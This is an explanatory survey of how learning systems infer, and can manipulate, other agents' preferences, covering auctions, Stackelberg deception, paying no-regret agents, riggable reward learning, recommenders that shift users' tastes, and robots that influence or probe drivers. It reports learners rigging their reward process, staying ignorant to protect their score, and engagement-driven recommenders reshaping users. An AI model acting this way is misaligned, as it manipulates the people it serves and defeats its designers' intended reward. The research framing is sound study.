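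Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that strategic bidding in real search-ad auctions reduced revenue. Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, survey ways bidders can manipulate a seller who learns. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives bidders simple strategies against sellers who explore first and exploit later, including some for bidders who know little about the auction. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies the reverse problem of how bidders who learn from experience can protect themselves against a strategic auctioneer.

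### Learning a follower's payoffs

A learner can also vary its own strategy and watch how another agent responds. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may be a random mix of actions, and a follower sees it and responds. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, use this example, with the leader's payoff first:

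| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader goes down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader goes up, the follower goes left and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to going up half of the time, left and right are equally good for the follower. The leader then gets 3.5 if the follower goes right, and can make sure the follower does so by going up very slightly less often.

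A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can find this point by trying different mixes. The follower goes right when "up" is rare and left when it is common, so there is a single boundary and bisection will find it. Going past this boundary greatly reduces the leader's payoff, unlike a wrong guess about where labels change. At 51% "up", the follower goes left and the leader gets only 1.51.

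With more actions, the possible mixes form a space that flat boundaries divide into regions, one for each response. Letchford and colleagues' algorithm tries random mixes until it has seen every response whose region is large enough to matter. It then bisects along lines between regions to locate the boundaries. The number of commitments it needs grows roughly as

(k log k) / ε + d × k² × L

where k is the number of follower actions, d the number of leader actions, ε the share of the space that the smallest relevant region fills, and L the number of bits of precision. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, likewise worked out how to guard physical targets by watching how attackers respond to randomised deployments.

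All this works if the follower answers honestly. Letchford and colleagues explicitly rule out misleading answers by assuming that the follower is new in every round or cares only about the current one.

### Imitating another type

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, show what can happen without that assumption. A ranger patrols one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one. Half the time the poacher is type A, who gains 3 from attacking area 1 unguarded and 1/3 from attacking area 2 unguarded. Otherwise the poacher is type B, who gains 1 from attacking either area unguarded. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher escapes.

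Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives the ranger 0.5 on average and the poacher 0. Against type B, the ranger does best by splitting the time evenly, which gives both sides 0. To tell the types apart, the ranger can spend 60% of the time in area 1, since type A will then attack area 1 and type B will attack area 2.

A type A poacher who recognizes this test can attack area 2 to look like type B. The poacher gives up 0.8 in every round of testing, but the ranger then switches to an even split, and the poacher gains 1 on average in every later round. The ranger's average over the two types drops from 0.25 to 0.

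The ranger can remove the incentive with almost no loss. After seeing type B behaviour, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B prefers area 2. An impostor must then also attack area 2 to keep passing as type B, and loses a third of a point on average instead of gaining 1. The ranger gives up 0.005 against type B, so the ranger's average over the two types is 0.2475.

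Such remedies are hard to find in larger games. Gan and colleagues proved that with many possible types, even a rough approximation of the leader's best policy is NP-hard to compute. If followers never deceived, the leader could quickly calculate the best strategy for each type separately. Deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to enjoy cooperating can persuade the leader to cooperate, which leaves both better off.

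*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) considers a follower who can imitate any payoffs, not just those of a known type, and gives a fast way to calculate the best ones to imitate. In one version of the paper's example, pretending raises the follower's payoff from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.9 to 0. However, no pretence can push the leader below the payoff it could guarantee itself against the most hostile follower.

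### Paying agents to reveal what they want

Payments can also serve as probes, even when the agents are still learning. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), several agents play the same game repeatedly while an outside principal, who doesn't know what they want, observes them. In each round, the principal attaches payments to their actions and can send each agent a signal. The agents choose without seeing that round's payments.

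The main assumption is that the agents use no-regret learning. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round, with the payments and the other agents' actions unchanged. Over T rounds, regret must stay below C√T for some constant C. If C is 1, the limit over 10,000 rounds is 100, or an average of 0.01 per round. Many common learning algorithms satisfy this, and the principal doesn't need to know which one an agent uses.

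Bisection can fail with such agents because their choices depend on past rounds. Suppose action A is worth 0.3 more to an agent than action B, and the agent favours whichever action would have earned more so far. After 100 rounds without payments, A is ahead by 30. If the principal now pays 0.5 for B, B is better by 0.2 per round, but B needs 150 rounds to catch up. A principal who watched for only 50 rounds would see the agent still favouring A and wrongly conclude that A is worth at least 0.5 more than B.

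Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the principal adjust the payments continually. After each round, it lowers the payment for an action in proportion to how much the agent used it and raises the others, so that the payments average 1. The agent keeps moving towards whatever pays best in total, and the principal keeps making that less attractive. On average, the payments settle where all actions are equally good for the agent:

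payment for an action = 1 − (its value to the agent − the average value of all actions)

In the example, the average payments approach 0.85 for A and 1.15 for B, and the difference of 0.3 is the agent's preference for A. As with comparisons, the principal learns only differences like this.

If there are several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them 2 for taking it, which is more than they could gain by doing anything else. A separate signal tells the remaining agent that it is free to choose. The agents must have low regret for each signal separately, so the regret an agent builds up while following instructions doesn't distort its behaviour when the principal studies it.

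Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed to learn every agent's preferences to within ε is at most

(a power of M) / ε²

where M is the number of combinations of actions. The dependence on ε is the best possible, because any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,500. The dependence on M is a bigger obstacle, since ten agents with just two actions each already have 1,024 combinations. The total payment can also grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and in some games no method can avoid this.

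After learning the preferences, the principal can use payments to steer the agents towards an outcome it prefers. Its average result, after subtracting the payments, approaches the best possible with full knowledge of the game. Zhang and colleagues say theirs is the first method to do this for arbitrary no-regret agents without knowing their preferences in advance. They contrast it with earlier results showing that a leader who can't pay can't, in general, work out a learning follower's payoffs without knowing how the follower learns.

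Related methods that use only signals, including one by Alanqary and colleagues from 2026, assume that agents choose what is best in the current round. It is an open question whether payments alone would be enough with several agents, and whether a principal could steer agents without first learning everything they want.

The no-regret assumption excludes most of the concealment described above. A no-regret learner compares its choices with what other actions would have earned under the payments it actually received. It doesn't have to consider that acting differently might have led to better payments later, as the buyer who refuses to pay 6 does. An agent that understood the steering stage could pretend to dislike the action the principal wants, to be paid more for it later. It could do this in a small share of rounds and still meet the regret limit, but the method runs long enough that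 those rounds barely affect the estimate. Pretending throughout the learning stage would break the limit, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent patient enough to do that.

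## Learning a preference versus changing it

A buyer who hides what they would pay still has a fixed value in mind, but a learner's actions can also change what a person wants. Suppose a recommender system assigns a 50% probability to a user preferring documentaries to comedies, and can test this in two ways. It can offer the user a fair choice between the two, after which the probability is equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 10%. Or it can fill the user's feed with documentaries for a month and then see what they watch, after which the probability rises to 90% nine times in ten and falls to 10% otherwise.

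Both methods reduce the entropy of the belief from 1 bit to 0.47, so they get the same bonus for reducing entropy. But the average final belief stays at 50% after the fair choice and rises to 82% after the month of documentaries. A learner that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed fact can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. If it could predict an average final belief of 82%, its belief should already be 82%. A predictable rise therefore means either that the documentaries change the user's taste or that the learner misreads the result, for example by inferring a preference for documentaries when the user had nothing else to watch.

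If the taste does change, we can separate the effect of changing it from the effect of observing it. Once the learner decides to show a month of documentaries, it can predict an 82% chance that the user will end up preferring them. This prediction has an entropy of 0.68 bits, a reduction of 0.32 bits before the learner has observed anything. The remaining 0.21 bits come from watching the user and are about the user's new taste. If users are equally likely to end up preferring documentaries whatever they liked before, the result reveals nothing about their original taste.

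### Why a learner might make people predictable

The argument that a reward for information could lead a learner to manipulate people has three premises:

1. The learner is rewarded for becoming more certain about what a person wants.
2. Some of its actions change what the person wants.
3. Its calculation doesn't separate certainty from finding out and certainty from changing the person.

If all three are true, the learner may do better by making people predictable than by understanding them. A campaign that left 99% of users preferring documentaries would reduce the entropy by 0.92 bits without any observations, compared with 0.53 bits for the fair choice. This is only a possibility, because the learner also needs an action that makes people more predictable without too great a drawback.

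One could deny the first premise by removing the information bonus, which a learner that plans over its beliefs doesn't need. But the task reward can create the same incentive to make people predictable if that makes them easier to please.

Another reply denies the second premise, that learning about something changes it. Labelling a photo doesn't change what is in it, and a driver's attention may stay the same for the few seconds of a merge, as Sadigh and colleagues assumed in their driving study. A recommender that someone uses every day for years is less likely to leave their tastes unchanged.

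A third option is to reject the last premise and reward the learner only for information about what the person wanted before it acted. The month of documentaries would then earn no bonus if it erased the original taste. But to calculate this reward, the learner needs a model of how its actions change people. If the model omits these effects, the learner will mistake every change it causes for information about what the person originally wanted.

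### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem for a learner that works out its reward function while acting on it. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, while being a doctor is worth only 1 under the doctor reward function. The child therefore has a reason to want the parent to recommend banking.

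A learning process is riggable if the learner's policy affects the average reward function it will end up with:

average reward function = sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × [sum over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R]

A history is everything the learner does and observes. If this average is the same for every policy, from every point in the process, the process is unriggable. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner is discovering:

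P(R | h) = sum over possible worlds w of P(R | w) × P(w | h)

Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say:

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. When the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career, and no fact about the world does.
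- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true, as the coin-flip case shows. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin flip decides whether a player plays white or black, and the player is normally rewarded if their own side wins. Before the flip, the player may swap the rewards, so that they are rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the player will choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, a recommender that turned every documentary fan into a comedy fan and vice versa would keep the average belief at 50%, so checking the average wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

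They also proved a partial converse. If we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, we can turn any unriggable process into an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the chess player still loses on purpose under the new description.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her is then worse whichever career is right, but the child still does it, because the child gets 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss of this kind, while every riggable one does for some relabelling of its reward functions.

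They then trained simulated learners on a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. Each learner weighted the two reward functions equally until it asked a parent.

| What the parents say | What the standard learner does | Reward as the learner scores it | Reward under the mother's answer | Reward with the counterfactual remedy |
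|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the learner walks to the mother to get an answer it could already predict. In the second, it can also predict the answer, but avoids asking because the answer would lower its score. A learner can therefore raise its score by staying ignorant as well as by becoming falsely certain.

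The counterfactual remedy in the last column has the learner work out what it would have been told if it had followed a fixed default policy, here going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to an instruction in an envelope. If we tell a machine to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can put in one of its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if we instead tell it to maximise the function we would have written had we never switched it on.

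This remedy requires the learner to predict events that never happened, and someone has to choose the default. If the father had been the default, his answer would have counted as correct. The remedy also makes later corrections harder. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so people would have to settle a great deal in advance.

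A second remedy is to add an algebraic correction that cancels any shift an action would cause in the average reward function. This makes any process unriggable, but it doesn't rule out tricks like the chess player's. The corrected reward function can also be bizarre. In one example it is 1.5 times one candidate reward function minus half of the other, so the learner is rewarded for doing badly on the second candidate, even though that might have been the right one.

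Even an uninfluenceable learning process leaves some motives for manipulation. If a fixed reward function counts how often a user smiles, the learner can't gain by changing that function but can gain by drugging the user.

### Recommenders that shift tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated what happens when the task reward favours predictable people. The recommenders were rewarded only for engagement, with no bonus for gaining information. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected their feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged.

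The researchers scored the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes with a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
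| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by moving nearly everyone towards the same small range of tastes. By their original standards, users got almost nothing from what they watched. The recommender that planned one step ahead shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The high total in the last row is unsurprising because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. More usefully, the simulation shows that removing the information bonus doesn't remove the incentive to make people predictable. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that shifting people's tastes would benefit the recommender. It therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real recommenders shift people's tastes. Carroll and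 colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had yet measured this.

They also tested whether a company could detect such shifts before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on 7,500 records of simulated users' past choices to predict how tastes would change. It overestimated the total for the long-term recommender without a penalty, predicting 8.91 instead of 6.33, but correctly ranked the penalised version higher. Inferring tastes from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, and a wrong assumption makes the estimates less accurate. The random feed is also an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, since a stream of random videos may change people's tastes too.

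### Whose preferences should count

If preferences change, a learner needs a rule for choosing which ones to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Judged by his preferences at the time, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the total of these scores over three or more steps will convert him.

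They define a system as influencing someone if that person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. Bob's case is an instance of a more general result. In a simple class of problems where a change in preferences is permanent, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will always cause the change if the changed person is easier to satisfy on average and the system plans far enough ahead.

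Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Planning only one step ahead prevents manipulation that takes several steps or benefits the system only later, but it can encourage clickbait because the system ignores the trust it will lose.

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight rules for what a system should maximise:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
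|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction by their final preferences | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Satisfaction by their original preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Can't help people improve their preferences |
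| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Allows clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| An outcome at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could have | Often allows only doing nothing |

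Serving people's original preferences can lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but an assistant serving his original preferences should still keep him writing.

The formulas also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise that Bob dislikes at first and later enjoys, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that are too cautious or make a difficult judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are tiny invented problems, which show that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

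### Influence for information and influence for reward

A car can influence another driver by edging towards their lane, either to get information about how the driver reacts or to get reward by making the driver slow down. One way to tell these purposes apart is to ask whether the car would still make the move if it couldn't observe the reaction. If it wouldn't, the purpose was information. In practice, many actions serve both purposes, and a car can use what it learns from a probe to influence the driver more effectively later.

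Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, call a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more than its initial policy did and leads the person to behave differently, whether or not the person benefits. Suppose a car's constant merging makes a driver angry and aggressive, which slows the car down. This is influence under the 2024 framework of Carroll and colleagues, which includes emotions among the things that can change, but not under the 2025 definition, because the car gained nothing.

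Their experiments measured effects on real people. In the first, a simulated car was rewarded for slowing people down, while the people earned points for getting further along the road. Each of 45 online participants and 10 people using a steering wheel met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car slowed them at first, but by the end the online participants were passing it more often and those with a steering wheel were getting further. The steering-wheel group had already practised until they could reach expert scores, so the change was probably a reaction to the car and not just better driving.

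This is also a problem for a learner that probes. If an attentive driver gets used to cars edging towards their lane and stops slowing down, a car with a fixed model will start to misclassify the driver as distracted, even if the driver isn't hiding anything.

Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that kept their influence for longer. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a drone. One version of the drone was rewarded for keeping people uncertain about its objective, so it switched at random between bold and cautious flying. This version spent less time backing away from people than one that did not account for how people adapt. This reverses the usual information bonus, since the robot is rewarded when the person learns less.

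In another study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of a car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The version that took people's adaptation into account was still slowing them down at the end. People found it less predictable than the other two and were more likely to say they had changed their driving because of it.

These studies show that robots can keep changing what people do over dozens of encounters, but not that they change what people want. Someone who brakes for a car in their way may be just as keen to get home as before. The drone study's main statistical test also appears to treat each crossing as independent evidence, although only 11 people made the crossings.

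### Probing people who haven't agreed to it

The case for probing is that a car that only waits may never find out whether a driver would let it in. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when the cars started far apart or the robot car was moving slowly, probing got it to its goal sooner, with near-misses in fewer than 2% of runs. (They counted a near-miss whenever the cars would have collided within a second at their current speeds.)

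Probing can also prevent mistakes. In the earlier example of a merging car, a probe with 90% accuracy reduces the share of merges that cut off an unwilling driver from 40% to 7%. A car that always waits never cuts anyone off, but it may hold up the traffic behind it.

The risk depends heavily on the situation. When the cars in Chen and colleagues' simulations started close together at high speed, a car that probed freely was quicker but caused many near-misses. At the intersection, it had more of them than the 35% rate that an older study had estimated for ordinary traffic. Their remedy was the expert-based limit on the information bonus described earlier. If the expert has taken an action n times in the same situation, they multiply the bonus by

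(0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

This is 1% for an action the expert never took, 17% after one demonstration and 67% after ten. The car then had far fewer near-misses. But the expert was one of the researchers, playing the robot car's owner and driving carefully. The people being probed had no say in what counted as acceptable, although they face some of the danger.

Probing can also leave them worse off. The probe in the merging example was worth 4.2 points to the car. Suppose it takes 1 point from the car and 4 points from the other driver, who has to brake. A car that counts only its own reward will probe, even though the total loss of 5 points is greater than the benefit. Small annoyances also add up when many cars do this. A commuter who is probed 20 times a day would face about 5,000 probes in a year of 250 working days, while each car's planner counts only one.

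People's ability to consent to being probed depends on the setting. Someone can decline to answer a question, and the owner of a household robot can agree to be probed, though their guests may not have agreed. The in-person participants in Sagheb and colleagues' studies gave written consent, but a driver next to a robot car on a public road has no chance to refuse. Announcing each probe would be more honest, but it would change the reaction the probe is meant to measure.

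Medical trials face a similar difficulty, and they handle it by asking patients to agree in advance to a randomly chosen treatment without being told which one they will get. A recommender could ask users whether they want to take part in experiments and let them leave at any time. A self-driving car can't ask other drivers for consent, so it has to limit its own behavior. It can keep to movements that a careful driver might make anyway and avoid forcing anyone to brake hard.

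Permission to learn someone's preferences doesn't include permission to change them. A system that might change them should ask first, because approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was welcome. For example, if a system turns someone into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, he will be glad that it showed them to him.
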